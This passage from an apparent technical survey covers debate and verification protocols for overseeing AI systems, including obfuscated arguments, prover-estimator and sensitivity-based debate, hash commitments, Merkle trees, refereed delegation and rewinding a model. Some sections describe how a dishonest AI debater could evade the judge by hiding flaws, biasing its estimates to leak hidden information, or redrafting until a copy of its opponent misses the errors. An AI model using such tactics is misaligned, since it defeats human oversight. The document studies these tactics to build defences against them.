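The proof relies on Alice fixing *w* before she writes the transcript, and fixing both before Bob objects. If she could change the plan afterwards, she could answer an objection about badly designed studies by excluding them, and an objection about having too few studies by letting them back in.

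The judge's work is the same as for the whole transcript, and a human again answers a constant number of questions. But the theorem starts the honest debater with a valid *w*, so it doesn't cover how hard the solution is to find. It also applies only to solutions that a person could verify by reading the entire argument, however long that took. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the human answers some questions wrongly. Bob may then name the right step and still lose.

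### Judges who do not always agree

People often disagree about the same question, and one person may answer it differently on different days. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore extend the model to a human who answers each question "yes" with some probability, drawing a new answer each time the judge asks it. Alice now claims that *M* would output "yes" with probability at least 2/3.

A transcript written in advance no longer proves much. Suppose the caffeine review depends on 20 studies, and a rater is equally likely to call each one sound or flawed. In an honest run, raters would accept about ten. Alice could write a transcript in which they accept all 20, which would happen in about one in a million honest runs. Bob cannot show that any line is wrong, because each records a verdict that a rater might well have given.

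The protocol therefore separates Alice's estimate from the outcome. At each step she states the probability of a "yes". Independent copies of Alice and Bob then each supply a number, and the fractional part of the sum gives a random number between 0 and 1 that neither debater controls. If it is no larger than Alice's stated probability, the step counts as a "yes", and the next step builds on it. Bob can stop the debate at any step if he thinks her estimate is wrong. The judge then puts the question to many raters and compares their answers with her estimate. If Alice said three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in a study and about three quarters do, she wins.

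Drawing all the random numbers first and letting Alice write the whole transcript afterwards would not work either. The judge has to tolerate small errors in her estimates, so whenever a random number falls close to the true probability, she can adjust her estimate slightly and choose the outcome. If this happens at one step in 300, a computation of 3,000 steps would give her about ten free choices, and so roughly 1,000 possible routes. If she could see the later numbers, she could follow each route to its end and pick one that finished in "yes". In the published proof, each step comes out as "yes" with exactly the probability that Alice stated, given everything that has happened so far, and this holds only if she states the probability before the number is drawn.

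If each of *T* estimates is off by about 1/*T*, the errors can still add up to shift the final probability by a constant amount. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that *M* is *K*-Lipschitz, meaning that changing every human probability by at most δ changes the final probability by at most *K*δ. The judge then needs O(K²) human answers. An honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 when her claim is true, and a dishonest Alice wins with probability at most 2/5 when it is false, so repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes the verdict reliable.

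The number of human answers does not depend on *T*, so human effort need not grow with the length of the argument, but the constants are too large to give a practical budget for a debate. With *K* = 1, the protocol as published has the judge collect about 20 million answers to the disputed question. The authors have checked a version of this theorem, with somewhat different constants, in Lean, a language for machine-verified proofs.

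### Flaws that neither side can locate

The contract protocol works because Bob can repeat all *T* steps himself. The graph theorem covers far longer answers, but only because it assumes Bob can search 10³⁰ points for a bad line. A real opponent may know that a fixed answer is false but be unable to locate the error.

For example, suppose *N* is a 600-digit product of two large secret primes, and Alice claims that *N* is prime. She commits to a table with one entry for every candidate divisor from 2 up to the square root of *N*, about 10³⁰⁰ entries, and marks each one "does not divide *N*". Exactly one entry is false. Bob can quickly show that *N* is not prime with the Miller–Rabin test, but the test does not reveal the factors. To win, he has to name the false entry, which means factoring *N*, and widely used encryption relies on the assumption that nobody can do this in a reasonable time.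 If Bob could name the entry, the judge could check it with one division.

Alice can commit to the whole table in one sentence because all her entries are the same, and she doesn't need to know which one is false. The table is an obfuscated argument of the kind Barnes and Christiano described in 2020, so committing to it does not stop her.

Barnes and Christiano use a similar example to explain why the judge cannot simply side with Bob. Bob can defend his conclusion with a proof that the primality test is reliable. Alice can reply that one of his steps must be wrong, though she cannot say which, and this is the same complaint he makes about her table. In this case they think the judge could probably tell the two arguments apart, because finding a factor is known to be hard and following the proof is not. They were more worried about physics problems. As far as they could tell, a dishonest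 debater could build this kind of argument for every physics question they had studied, and nothing would distinguish it from an honest one.

The proposal in the comments on their post was that both sides write out a full argument and quote from it. This would rule out such tables, because the opponent could read and check every line. According to the reply, if the debaters run in polynomial time, the method covers MA, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a randomised program can check in polynomial time. The original claim was that debate could cover all of PSPACE, where the full argument may be exponentially long.

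Barnes and Christiano also question whether a debate is still useful once the whole argument is written down. With enough computing power to check every step, developers could use a model trained to imitate a human to read both arguments and look for flaws. Doubly-efficient debate, which came three years later, partly answers this. It is also limited to arguments that debaters can write out, but its verdict rests on a real person's judgement of the disputed step, whereas a model that checks everything has to imitate people correctly at every step.

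Writing everything out also burdens the author. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of a programmer who submits a large software change. To satisfy the 2023 protocol, the programmer would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

### Arguments that can survive some errors

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in that 2025 paper, again uses arguments that nobody writes out in full. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then chooses one to pursue and must say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She splits that claim in turn, and Bob gives probabilities for the new parts. If these imply a different probability for the claim than the one he gave before, Alice takes points from Bob if she predicted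 the direction of the change and loses points if she got it wrong. After *d* rounds, a human judges the last small claim.

Alice, rather than Bob, now has to locate an error, and she gains nothing from a flaw she cannot find. In the factoring example, Bob can say that each range of divisors has a small chance of containing a factor, and Alice cannot show that any of his figures is unreasonable.

However, Bob can also cast doubt on a true argument by assigning a slightly low probability to each of its many parts. To be sure of winning, an honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument, and she must be able to answer every smaller claim in it correctly. A step is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, even if the errors tend to occur together. Bob's protection against a dishonest Alice does not depend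 on stability. If a true answer has only unstable arguments, the protocol will reject it.

This guarantee concerns averages over many questions, so individual verdicts may be wrong. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him by a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, and the authors note that nobody could run it. The bound on his size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where *q* is the number of parts in each split. For ten parts, this factor is about a billion. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability incorrectly.

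A fixed answer still plays a role at the end of this debate. The last claim concerns a few bits of an underlying proof that nobody has written down. Alice supplies these bits without seeing any record of the debate, so she cannot fit them to the path the debate took.

The October 2026 protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* handles the same kind of argument more simply. After each split, Bob can show that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the smaller claims, in which case she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks one of those claims at random and continues with it, so he does not have to know which claim is false.

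Suppose Alice says that a statistical method is sound because most of 99 published papers support it. If she lists 66 papers in favour, at least 17 of them must be wrong before the majority changes. Bob picks one of the 66 at random, and if her conclusion is false, he has at least a 26 per cent chance of picking a wrong one. If she lists only 50 in favour, a single error reverses the result, and his chance may be as low as 2 per cent. The rules set a maximum sensitivity ρ, which gives Bob at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a wrong paper when Alice's conclusion is false. In this example, ρ is about 4 with 66 papers in favour and 50 with 50 in favour.

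In general, Bob gives each smaller claim a weight so that any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is the sensitivity. Bob uses weights that achieve this minimum and picks claims with probability proportional to their weights. Alice's table of divisors fails this test because one false entry is enough to refute it, so each entry needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity equals the number of entries.

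With five levels at sensitivity 4, the chance is at least 1 in 1,024 per run, whereas checking every claim in a tree with 99 branches at each level would mean visiting about 9.5 billion. The guarantee is also stronger than that of prover-estimator debate, because it holds for each individual question and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

The protocol assumes that all parties agree in advance on the rule that combines the smaller answers, that an honest Alice can find a tree of low sensitivity and answer every claim in it, and that the human judges the last claim correctly. Long mathematical proofs do not meet these assumptions, because one false step can invalidate the whole proof. The 2025 paper suggests leaving mathematical claims to machine-checked proofs and debating only the claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

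*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no other protocol can do much better under the same conditions. If every step of the argument has sensitivity at least ρ, Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρᵈ human judgements to tell a true claim from a false one reliably, even if they can see the entire tree. The proof assumes that the final claims are all different and that human judgement is a black box. Dropping the black-box assumption in the way the classical theorems require would mean reading the code of human judgement. The authors think this is implausible, but they hope that relaxing the assumption less drastically might help.

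### Choosing among correct answers

Even a protocol that always reached the right verdict would leave Alice some choice about which valid answer to commit to. In the colouring game, swapping red and blue throughout turns one valid colouring into another. Three colours can be rearranged in six ways, so Alice can convey more than two bits of information through the colouring she commits to, and no challenge will succeed against her.

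*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies this freedom in the step-by-step protocol for random human judgements. In one example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and Alice also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. She can win honestly on safety while choosing evidence that points towards neglect.

In Holland and colleagues' formal model, Alice knows a hidden fact with two possible values. She adds a small amount Δ to every probability she reports if the fact has one value and subtracts it if it has the other. They prove that if Δ is less than 1/(16*d*), her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that *M* outputs "yes". Here *d* is a precision setting of at least 150*K*. The information the judge receives about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*,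 until the judge has learned nearly all there is to know. Their discussion gives the rate as Δ*T*, but the rate in the theorem is Δ²*T*.

The difference affects how soon this becomes a problem. With *K* = 1, the largest safe bias is about 1 in 2,400, and at that bias Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after nearly 6 million steps. The theorem also assumes that no step is close to certain, since a step that always comes out the same way cannot be biased.

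Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob object to a persistent drift as well as to a single bad estimate. The judge averages the errors in Alice's reports over the last *W* steps, which exposes biases about √*W* times smaller than a one-step check can detect. Under this rule, an Alice whose bias is at least 1/(*d*√*W*) wins with probability at most 1/150, while an unbiased Alice with a true claim wins with probability at least 3/5. The rule requires the judge to examine more steps, and it covers only this way of leaking information, so it would not affect the choice between two valid colourings.

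## Hash commitments and the opening of single pages

When a debater keeps its own document, the judge needs a way to check that a page hasn't changed since the debater wrote it. Cryptographers have worked on this problem since the early 1980s. In their usual solution, the judge keeps a 32-byte hash, however long the document is.

### Flipping a coin by telephone

Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, imagines a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to toss a coin to decide who gets the car. If Bob calls the toss and Alice then reports the result, she can always say he lost. Blum prevents this by having her fix her part of the toss before Bob guesses.

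Alice and Bob agree on a one-way function *f*, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Alice picks a whole number *x* and sends Bob *f*(*x*). Bob guesses whether *x* is even or odd. Alice then sends *x*, and Bob computes *f*(*x*) to check that she has not switched to another number.

The toss is fair if the commitment is binding, meaning Alice cannot open it in two different ways, and hiding, meaning Bob learns nothing from *f*(*x*) that would help him guess. Rivest's *Unconditionally Secure Commitment and Oblivious Transfer Schemes* describes binding in terms of Bob, who will accept only one value after Alice has committed.

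An ordinary one-way function might reveal whether *x* is even, so Blum uses square roots instead. Bob multiplies two secret primes, each of which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and sends Alice the product *n*. Alice picks *x* and sends back the remainder of *x*² on division by *n*. Four numbers below *n* have squares with that remainder. The Jacobi symbol, which anyone can compute quickly, is +1 for two of them and −1 for the other two. Bob guesses the symbol of the number Alice picked.

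With *n* = 3 × 7 = 21 and *x* = 2, Alice sends 4. The squares of 2, 5, 16 and 19 all leave a remainder of 4. The symbol is −1 for 2 and 19 and +1 for 5 and 16, so Bob cannot work out which symbol Alice has, however much computing power he uses. To cheat, Alice would have to claim that she had picked a root with the other symbol, such as 5. But 5 − 2 = 3 and 5 + 2 = 7 are the two factors of 21. With large numbers too, anyone who knows two roots with different symbols can easily factor *n*, so Alice is bound as long as she cannot factor it.

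Blum proposed a 160-digit *n* and assumed that 1,000 Cray-1 supercomputers could not factor it in five years. He also set a five-year limit on bringing disputes to court, because he did not expect the factors to stay secret for longer. Mathematicians factored a number of this size and form in 2003. Commitments in a debate have to stay binding only until the verdict, but if an auditor reopens the case ten years later, they must have stayed binding until then.

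Alice also has to check *n*, since Bob could cheat by choosing one for which all the roots of any square have the same symbol. Bob sends her 80 squares, she replies with 80 random signs, and he must return a root of each square with the sign she asked for. With a bad *n*, he would have a 1 in 2 chance of meeting each request and about a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of meeting all 80. Bob has to fix the squares before he learns which roots Alice wants, and this order matters for the same reason as in debate.

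### A random string and a digest

Commitments today usually rely on a cryptographic hash function *H*, which turns a text of any length into a short digest, typically of 256 bits. To commit to a message *m*, Alice picks a random string *r* and sends the judge

c = H(r, m).

To open the commitment she sends *r* and *m*, and the judge recomputes the digest.

If Alice wants to change *m* later, she needs a different *r′* and *m′* with the same digest. Two inputs with the same digest are called a collision. Collisions must exist, because there are more texts than digests, but for a good hash function nobody knows a faster way to find one than trial and error. If Alice computes *k* digests, she has about *k*²/2 pairs to compare, and each pair has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of matching. She therefore needs about 2¹²⁸ digests to find a collision. At 10²¹ digests a second, that would take about 11 billion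 years. If she started only after sending *c*, she would have to match one particular digest, which takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. The lower figure applies to a debate, because Alice may prepare both versions of her answer in advance.

The random string hides the answer. If Alice committed to "Alaska" without it, Bob could hash the name of every holiday destination and see which digest matched. With a random 256-bit *r*, he would also have to guess *r*.

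The length of *r* has to be fixed in advance. If it isn't, and the software simply joins the two strings before hashing them, Alice can commit with *r* = "7f" and *m* = "not effective", then open the commitment with *r* = "7fnot " and *m* = "effective". Both pairs produce the same text when joined, so she can reverse her answer without finding a collision.

The judge must also accept only one digest from each debater. If the judge accepted two in the four-point colouring game, Alice could commit to one colouring whose only bad pair is AB and another whose only bad pair is CD. At least one of them would pass the check on any pair Bob named, and she would open that one.

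Nobody has proved that collisions are hard to find. Guan and colleagues doubt that scalable oversight should rest on assumptions of this kind. They point to two AI-discovered results from 2026, still under review, that if correct would refute a standard conjecture about hard problems and lead to a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography. Neither result is an attack on a hash function. Still, a company that uses a hash to bind a dishonest debater to its answer is assuming that finding collisions is too hard for what may be its most capable system.

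### Opening page 6 of 8

If Alice hashes her whole document at once, she cannot open page 6 alone, since the judge needs every other page to recompute the digest. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this. In the definition given by *Outsourcing Computation* (2019), the leaves are the digests of separate blocks of data, and each node above them is the digest of its two children joined together. For a document of eight pages the tree looks like this, where h56 is the digest of h5 and h6:

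```
                    top
            /                \
        h1234                h5678
       /     \              /     \
    h12       h34        h56       h78
    / \       / \        / \       / \
  h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Alice computes all 15 digests and sends the judge only the top one. When Bob contests page 6, she sends the page with three further digests, h5, h78 and h1234. These are the siblings of the nodes on the path from page 6 to the top. The judge's software then works upwards:

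1. It hashes page 6 to get h6.
2. It hashes h5 and h6 to get h56.
3. It hashes h56 and h78 to get h5678.
4. It hashes h1234 and h5678, and compares the result with the top digest it has stored.

If the two agree, page 6 is the page Alice committed to. If a different page also passed, the two calculations would start from different texts and end at the same digest, so at some step two different inputs would have given the same output, which is a collision. Alice also can't pass off page 3 as page 6, because the software puts h5 on the left, h78 on the right and h1234 on the left, and only the sixth leaf has its siblings in those places.

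Each doubling of the document adds one digest to an opening. A document of 1,024 pages takes ten digests, or 320 bytes, which is about a tenth of the size of a 3,000-character page. A million pages take 20 digests. Opening two pages together takes fewer digests than opening them separately, because their paths meet below the top of the tree. If a 100-page summary, padded with blank pages to 128, contradicts itself on pages 17 and 62, the judge needs 11 digests for both pages instead of 14.

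The tree fixes only the wording of page 6, so Alice may still argue about what it means.

### Long proofs opened in a few places

In 1992 Joe Kilian used a hash tree to make probabilistically checkable proofs usable even when they are far too long to send. In his protocol the prover keeps the text and the judge gets the tree's top digest:

1. The prover encodes its proof so that any false claim is wrong in many places, builds a tree over the encoding, and sends the top digest.
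2. The judge picks places at random and sends the list.
3. The prover opens those places with their sibling digests.
4. The judge checks each path to the top, then applies the test for the proof to the opened symbols.

Each opening takes 40 digests if the encoding has 2⁴⁰ symbols, about a trillion. A judge who reads 100 places receives about 128 kilobytes. Cryptographers call the result an argument rather than a proof, because a prover with unlimited computing power could find collisions and answer each query however it liked.

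Silvio Micali's *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) removes the exchange between prover and verifier. The prover hashes the top digest to get the list of places to open, then publishes the digest and the openings together for anyone to check later. A dishonest prover can then make a trivial change to its text, get a new digest and a new list, and repeat until the list misses the errors. If the test catches a false claim 99.9 per cent of the time, about 1,000 private attempts are enough. Designers therefore have to make the error rate so small that retrying is hopeless. The default target in Flock, a recent system that Guan and colleagues use for comparison, is that cheating should take about 2¹²⁸ operations.

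In a debate, Bob chooses which place to challenge after reading the text, so Alice cannot work out his choice from the digest. But she may be able to run a private copy of Bob, particularly if one model plays both sides in training. She could then redraft her answer until the copy finds nothing to contest. This improves the answer if Bob recognises every error, but if he misses some kinds, those are the errors that will remain.

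Guan and colleagues point out that a prover who builds a tree normally has to compute the whole text to hash it. This rules out a tree over the colouring of 10³⁰ points in any practical debate. Alice can still build one over the false table of 10³⁰⁰ divisors, because every entry in that table is the same. If she pads the table with more copies of that entry, all the nodes on each level of the tree are identical, and she can reach the top digest with about 1,000 hash computations.

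### Two servers and a disputed step

The closest worked-out parallel to debate comes from cloud computing. A client with a weak computer wants a long calculation done but does not trust any single company to do it correctly. In refereed delegation, the client gives the same job to two or more servers and can work out the right answer if at least one of them is honest. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) developed this idea into a working system.

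With two servers, the client accepts their result at once if they agree. If they disagree, it searches for a step at which their calculations diverge. *VerSum* (van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2014) describes the search. The client asks both servers to commit to the machine's state halfway through the job by sending a digest of everything in its memory and registers. If the two digests match, the client asks for a digest of the state three quarters of the way through, and otherwise one quarter. It keeps halving the interval until it finds two neighbouring steps where the servers agree on the state after the first and disagree after the second.

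For example, in a job of 2²⁰ steps (just over a million), one server might make a false entry at step 700,001 and calculate correctly from there. The servers start from the same state but report different results. Their digests match at step 524,288, differ at 786,432, match at 655,360 and differ at 720,896. After 20 questions, the client has found that the digests match after step 700,000 and differ after step 700,001. The two servers have sent 40 digests in total, or 1,280 bytes.

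The client now runs step 700,001 itself and needs only the parts of memory that the step uses. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) defines the digest of a machine state as the root of a hash tree over the words in memory. A single instruction reads and writes a fixed number of words, so a server can open only those words. If the instruction writes a word, the client replaces the old word with the new one and recomputes the digests above it to get the correct digest for the next state. With a gigabyte of memory in 32-byte words, each opening takes 25 digests, and a step that touches four words takes about 3.3 kilobytes in all.

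The dishonest server can give inconsistent answers, choosing each digest after seeing the client's earlier questions, and its states may match the honest server's again after they have differed. The client still always has one point where the servers agree and a later point where they disagree, so the search must end at a step where they agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it. Only the honest server's step follows from the agreed state.

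Canetti and colleagues built Quin, a prototype that applies the protocol to ordinary Windows programs, and tested it on live cloud servers. They report that it was practical and efficient for both the client and the servers. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), adds a one-round protocol that makes no assumptions about computing power but works only for calculations that split well into parallel parts.

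VerSum gives some idea of the servers' workload. It applies the same kind of search to calculations over Bitcoin's public record of transactions, which held 14 gigabytes when van den Hooff and colleagues ran their tests. A server had to build about 365 gigabytes of hashed data, some 26 times the input, to list all unspent bitcoins in a form that a client could check. It could then answer 4,000 queries a second.

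VerSum also shows how a judge can use points on which both sides agree. One of its examples has three functions: F(x) = G(x) + H(x), G(x) = 2 × H(2x) and H(x) = x + 1. A server that computes F(5) records each call and its result, including H(10) = 11, G(5) = 22 and H(5) = 6, and ends with 28. If a second server records G(5) = 24 but agrees that H(10) = 11, the client only has to double 11 to check G(5). It takes H(10) from the record instead of recomputing it, however much work that would involve.

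Brown-Cohen and colleagues use almost the same search in their halving protocol, but there Alice sends the judge the whole contents of memory at each midpoint, about 2 million bits in the earlier example of a million steps. If she sent digests instead, 20 midpoints would take 5,120 bits plus a few openings at the end, and Bob could compare each digest with one from his own run. Their theorem protects the judge even from a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power, but with digests the judge would be protected only from debaters who cannot find collisions.

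Alice could also commit to the whole transcript at the start. *Outsourcing Computation* treats a calculation as a table with one row for each step. It builds a hash tree over each row and then another over the roots of those trees, so one digest commits to the entire table. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) still searches in stages but uses fewer rounds by requesting several states in each. With 32 states per round, a million steps take four rounds instead of 20, but the challenged party sends 128 digests instead of 20.

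All of these systems depend on there being one right state after every step. Two honest servers that run the same program produce identical digests, so a difference proves that at least one server is wrong. But two honest writers who each summarize quantitative easing in 100 pages will differ in the first sentence, so Bob cannot find a bad page by comparing Alice's digests with those of his own version. He has to read and understand her text, and the judge, with no final instruction to execute, has to decide whether the opened page is wrong. These systems closely parallel debate only when both sides follow the same written procedure, as in doubly-efficient debate.

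The client also accepts any answer on which the servers agree. *Specular* (2022) therefore requires that they not collude, and treats agreement as safe because it assumes one of them is honest. Competition may give the servers a reason to be honest. *Refereed Learning* (2025) reports that one protocol from this line of work is used commercially, in an application where the provers compete and the protocol rewards them for telling the truth.

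### Dispute games on blockchains

On a blockchain such as Ethereum, thousands of computers repeat every calculation, which makes long ones expensive. The Arbitrum network runs transactions elsewhere and posts a digest of the outcome to Ethereum. Anyone who disagrees has about a week to challenge it. A program on Ethereum then acts as referee while the two sides narrow their dispute to a single step, which the program executes itself. *Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts* gives security proofs for such a referee with two or more servers. If nobody objects within the week, the outcome stands even if it is wrong, so the network needs at least one honest party who has repeated the calculation and is watching for wrong outcomes.

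If an operator posted a digest but withheld the transactions, such a party could not repeat the calculation to find a step to contest, so Arbitrum's main network also publishes the transactions on Ethereum. Delay is harder to deal with, because the referee cannot tell a cheat who has gone silent from an honest party who has lost its connection. Each side gets a limited amount of time and loses when it runs out. Under Arbitrum's earlier rules, disputes took place between one pair at a time, so an attacker willing to lose one deposit after another could delay a correct outcome. Its current protocol, BoLD, in use since 2025, lets one honest party defend the correct outcome against all its rivals at once and caps the total delay.

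### An answer the opponent can read

Blum's coin toss works only if Bob learns nothing about Alice's choice before he guesses, but in a debate he has to read Alice's whole answer before he chooses a challenge. Alice therefore sends the judge a digest and sends Bob the full text, and Bob builds the hash tree himself to check that they match. For 1,024 pages, this requires 2,047 hash computations, which take a fraction of a second.

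If Bob gets no text, the digest is useless to him, even as evidence that a text exists. Alice could write seven pages, put 32 random bytes where the digest of page 5 should be, and get a top digest that looks like any other. She could never open page 5, but Bob would find this out only if he asked for that page.

A digest can also match a text that nobody can read. Suppose Alice encrypts page 60 with a key as long as the page, commits to the scrambled version and offers the key on request. For any text of that length, some key turns the scrambled page into that text. She can wait for the challenge, choose a text for page 60 and work out the key that produces it, and every digest will still match. If she commits to the key as well, the page is fixed, but Bob still has to choose his challenge without reading it. The rules have to require plain text on every page, and the judge should treat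 an unreadable page as blank.

Bob may also falsely claim that page 400 never arrived. A judge who holds only a digest cannot tell which of them is at fault, but does not need to. The software can order Alice to open page 400 to Bob, which means sending one page and 320 bytes. If she does, the debate continues; otherwise, she loses.

That penalty is essential. Laur (2008), in *A Crash Course to Coin Flipping*, states one fairness guarantee for this kind of toss only for cheats who do not stop early. If Alice hangs up when she sees that she has lost, and the couple toss again, her chance of getting the car rises from 1/2 to 3/4. If she can hang up as often as she likes, she is certain to get it. In the colouring game, she would refuse to open whenever Bob named the bad pair. To deal with this problem, Blum wrote a procedure for a judge. Both sides sign their messages. The judge finds a party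 guilty of cheating if they cannot produce a message they have replied to, and can force an unfinished toss to its end.

van den Hooff and colleagues have a gentler rule for stored data: if a server leaves out a digest that the client needs, the check fails. A client with other servers can simply turn to one of them. The judge in a debate has nobody else to ask for Alice's page, so a failed check has to count against her. This will sometimes punish an honest debater for a crashed disk or a lost connection. A time limit with some slack, like Arbitrum's, reduces the risk, and storing the text with the judge removes it.

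### When the judge needs a hash

The judge in a debate doesn't have time to read the whole answer but can usually store it, since a document of 1,024 pages takes up about 3 megabytes. If the software that runs the debate receives the whole text before Bob makes his challenge, and neither debater can edit the stored copy, the answer is fixed. Alice cannot refuse to open a page or send Bob one version and the judge another, because the software gives both of them pages from the same file. Adding a digest would not bind her any further, so for documents of the kind Irving and colleagues describe, their rule needs no cryptography.

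A digest is useful when the text is too big to keep. The full record of a million steps with 100,000 bits of memory at each is about 12.5 gigabytes. For a million such debates, a developer would need 12.5 petabytes to store the records but only 32 megabytes to store the digests. A developer who stores only the digests depends on the debaters to keep their records, or be able to reproduce them, until the opponent has finished with them.

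A hash commitment is also useful when the judge does not trust whoever keeps the file. A company that runs its own debates might replace an embarrassing page before a regulator asks for the record, and a debater with access to the storage might do the same during the debate. If the company has to send the regulator a top digest before each challenge, the regulator can later ask for any page and check it against that digest. The record keeper must not be able to change the regulator's copy of the digest, since anyone who can change both the file and the digest can make them match again.

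A third use is to fix both answers before either side has seen the other's. If Bob can read Alice's summary before he writes his own, he can copy the good parts and use the rest to attack her weak points. A trusted server can collect both texts and release them together. Two companies that do not trust a common server can exchange commitments first, then send each other their full texts before any challenge begins. Hiding matters here, but only until both commitments have arrived. Bob could also send Alice's commitment back to her as his own, wait until she opens it, and open his in the same way. His answer would then match hers even though he had not seen it when he committed. Hashing the debater's name together with *r* and *m* prevents this.

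During training, one developer will often run both debaters, the judge and the storage, in which case a hash adds little for an answer of ordinary length. Guan and colleagues observe that designers of proof systems have relied on hashing because the checker usually does not control the prover's machine, whereas a developer who can save and restore a model's state does have that control.

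## Rewinding a model in place of a hash

A developer who runs the model can hold it to an answer without keeping the text or a hash of it. The developer saves the model's state when it finishes the answer. To read page 6, the developer restores that state and asks for the page. To read page 60, the developer restores the same state, so the model has no memory of the earlier request. Guan and colleagues call a protocol that works this way a rewindable interactive proof.

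They describe the model as a function that takes the messages it has received and returns its next message, and the judge may apply that function to any sequence of messages. For a language model without tools, rewinding can therefore mean resending the same conversation, including any private reasoning the model has already written, with a different final question.

### Why one saved state gives one text

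In the four-point colouring game, suppose Alice says she has a valid colouring but does not write it down. The judge saves her state, picks the pair AB and asks for the colour of A. She says red. If the judge then asked about B in the same conversation, she would say blue and pass.

The judge instead restores the saved state before asking about B. Alice then can't tell that the judge has already asked about A, so her reply can depend only on the saved state and the question about B. The saved state therefore fixes her replies for all four points before the judge picks a pair, and a random check catches her at least one time in six, just as if she had written the colouring down. The judge must ask about one point at a time, because Alice would know from a single question about A and B which pair to colour correctly.

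Guan and colleagues prove this for protocols with several rounds, in which Alice fixes one text, hears from the judge and then fixes another. Let ρ₁, …, ρⱼ₋₁ be the judge's messages before she fixes her *j*-th text. Her reply about place *q* in that text is

sⱼ(q) = P(ρ₁, …, ρⱼ₋₁, q),

where *P* is the function that gives her next message. Once the earlier messages are fixed, *sⱼ* has exactly one symbol for each place, so it is an ordinary text. Another prover could have written it out in full beforehand, and the judge would have read the same symbols. Alice therefore has no better chance of passing a false claim than a prover who commits to the whole text. This holds even if she has unlimited computing power, because the argument does not rely on any problem being hard to solve.

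The result makes a large family of existing protocols usable. In *Interactive Oracle Proofs*, Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and Spooner define proofs in which the prover sends long messages and the judge reads only a few parts of each. Sending such messages is impractical, but a rewound model can keep them and supply the parts the judge asks for.

### Comparison with a second copy and a hash tree

The judge can also bind Alice to a fixed text by questioning two separated copies of her, a use of the two-prover method that Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser study in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*. The judge asks one copy *q* questions and repeats one of them, chosen at random, to the other. If just one of the first copy's answers differs from what the other copy would say, the judge has a 1/*q* chance of repeating that question and noticing the difference.

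The guarantee therefore weakens as the judge asks more questions. If a false claim passes a rewindable proof with probability at most *e*, Guan and colleagues' bound for the version with two copies is

1 − (1 − e)/q.

With *e* = 1/3 and 100 questions, the bound is 99.3 per cent. The judge would have to run the protocol 165 times and require Alice to pass every time to bring the bound back down to 1/3. In principle the two methods can settle the same problems, but rewinding achieves the original bound in one run.

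A hash tree does not weaken the guarantee in this way, but it is impractical for the graph of 10³⁰ points. With rewinding, Alice can commit to a colouring without computing it. If she has a rule that gives the colour of any point in one second, the judge can save her state, let Bob name two points, and restore the saved state before asking her for each colour.

Rewinding can also save memory in a long calculation. Guan and colleagues note that instead of storing its record, a model could recompute it when the judge asks for part of it. The model would have to repeat the calculation, including any questions to an outside source, in every round.

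### Checking one model without an honest opponent

Guan and colleagues' main protocol has no opponent. It does not assume that any model is truthful, but it works only for robust computations, which tolerate up to a fraction ε of judgements being wrong.

Chen, Kalai and Xi introduced this setting in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026). They needed some restriction because Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had proved in 2025 that one prover cannot efficiently convince a judge about every computation that consults a black box, such as human judgement. If the output depends on a million unpredictable judgements all being right, the judge has to check all of them. Chen, Kalai and Xi argue that robustness is a natural assumption when people supply the judgements, because people make mistakes and an output that a few mistakes could reverse would not mean much.

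Suppose a model has to decide whether a company broke a certain law, following a written procedure that asks a human expert 10,000 yes-or-no questions about the company's records. The check then works as follows:

1. Alice predicts the expert's answer to each question and records every other step of the procedure.
2. She encodes the record so that an error in any of those other steps affects many places.
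3. The judge reads a few places to confirm that the recorded answers do lead to her conclusion.
4. The judge picks some of the recorded answers at random and puts the same questions to the expert.
5. Alice passes if the record is consistent and every sampled answer matches the expert's.

The judge cannot tell from the encoding whether the expert would say yes to question 4,317, so the judge relies on robustness for that. If Alice's conclusion is false and ε is 0.3, more than 3,000 of her recorded answers must be wrong. One wrong answer may change which question the procedure asks next, so Guan and colleagues compare each recorded answer with the right answer to the question that the earlier recorded answers lead to.

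A random sample of *t* answers misses all the wrong ones with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. To bring this down to 2⁻⁴¹, or about one in 2 trillion, the judge needs

t ≥ 41 ln 2 / (−ln(1 − ε)).

For ε = 0.3 this gives 80 checks, however many questions the procedure has. For ε = 0.01 it gives 2,828, and for ε = 0.0001 about 284,000, which is more than the 10,000 questions in the example. The method therefore saves little when a few judgements decide the outcome.

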